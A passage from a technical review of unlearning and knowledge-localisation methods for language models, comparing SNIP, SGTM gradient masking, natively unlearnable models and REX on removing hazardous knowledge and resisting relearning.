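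The random placement of the data also limits the test. Ordinary training may concentrate a fact in a few neurons or spread it through the model, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localised in models like these. LACUNA's masks assign each group of data to individual weights scattered across the model, so every neuron has roughly the same share of them. A method that selects whole neurons therefore could not raise its precision by choosing better ones. The researchers built LACUNA with these scattered masks, although the models memorised the data about equally well when they tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads.

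The most important difference for CKU is that LACUNA evaluates the weights that unlearning changes, while CKU uses scores to select weights to protect. LACUNA's models could still be used to test protection, because the retained details also have a known location. A researcher could compute SNIP scores on questions about the retained people and check whether the weights that store those details rank higher than the rest. Fisher scores, gradients alone and random scores could be tested the same way. Nobody has published these results. A good result would show that SNIP can find the weights that store specific useful facts, but not that it can find the weights used for grammar or reasoning, because training on ordinary text could place those abilities anywhere in the model.

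### Where knowledge is and where to change it

Knowing exactly where a model stores knowledge might not show which weights to train. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it. Their score located the facts with a precision of 0.981, measured the same way as LACUNA's. Yet unlearning worked better in the adapter for 35 of 36 targets, so in only 17 cases was the better place to unlearn a fact also where it was stored. Adapters differ from ordinary weights in more than location, which may explain much of this result.

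The researchers propose ranking neurons by the predicted effects of an unlearning step instead:

score = (forgetting − largest predicted damage) / (change on neutral text + ε)

They estimate each effect by multiplying each weight's proposed change by the relevant loss gradient and summing the products. For retained knowledge, this is the sum of g_k r_k from the opening section, restricted to one neuron. The score therefore requires no assumption about where anything is stored. It also depends on the unlearning objective. The neurons it selected for NPO and SimNPO overlapped by only about a quarter.

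The gain over random selection was very small. On questions derived from TOFU, a version of the method that can revise its selection during training beat random neurons by 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO on the paper's combined measure of forgetting and damage. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298. Random selection also beat seven of the other nine selection methods under both objectives, much as Lee and colleagues had found. On LACUNA's larger model, the new method did better than three rivals under each of NPO and SimNPO. With Gradient Difference, the ranking of methods depended on the type of detail and the random seed.

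This is another reason to rank weights in CKU by how much damage small changes to them would do. Protecting a weight that stores a useful fact achieves little if unlearning would barely have changed it.

### Choosing the location before training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can avoid the search by deciding in advance where the harmful knowledge will go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every block for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. In their main experiment, the reserved part was 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads per block. The rules depend on how the developer has labelled the text:

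| Training text | Reserved part while the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as the unwanted subject | on | reserved part only |
| labelled as other subjects | off | everything else |
| unlabelled | on | all |

SGTM masks gradients, as CKU does, but it does this when the model first learns the material, so it needs no importance scores. It also switches off the reserved part of the model on some of the harmless text, which trains the model to work without that part.

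The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given loss on general subjects, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the subjects closest to biology, its final loss was between those of the two filters, so it kept useful material that strict filtering discarded. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

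Filtering fails when biology appears in articles with other labels. SGTM works better in this case because unlabelled text on the unwanted subject tends to update the part of the model that already specialises in it. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 0.7% of that unlabelled text. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

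The Wikipedia experiment also included a relearning test, in which the researchers fine-tuned each model until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning biology took seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU, and the same time as after strict filtering, which suggests that the SGTM model was learning it more or less from scratch. Some of the delay may be because the SGTM model was slightly weaker in general. At the same general loss, SGTM and a weakly filtered model relearned at similar rates in the later stages. The models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so all of these results are based on loss.

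Reserving a part of the model for every subject becomes impractical when a developer may have to remove any one of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead give each document a random selection of neurons from a shared pool. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Every article used the same 500 neurons per layer, plus 100 from a pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's 100 neurons removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts also found in others, much as retraining without the article did.

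These methods cannot help with a model that has already been trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues described a way to move hazardous knowledge within a finished mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text runs without them. The developer then removes the copies and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

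On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, cutting out the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and changed MMLU by less than three points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. With RMU alone, it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. However, REX puts the removable experts back for this fine-tuning and cuts them out again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. These figures therefore apply to a developer's own later training, and someone who fine-tuned the public model without those experts might recover more hazardous knowledge.
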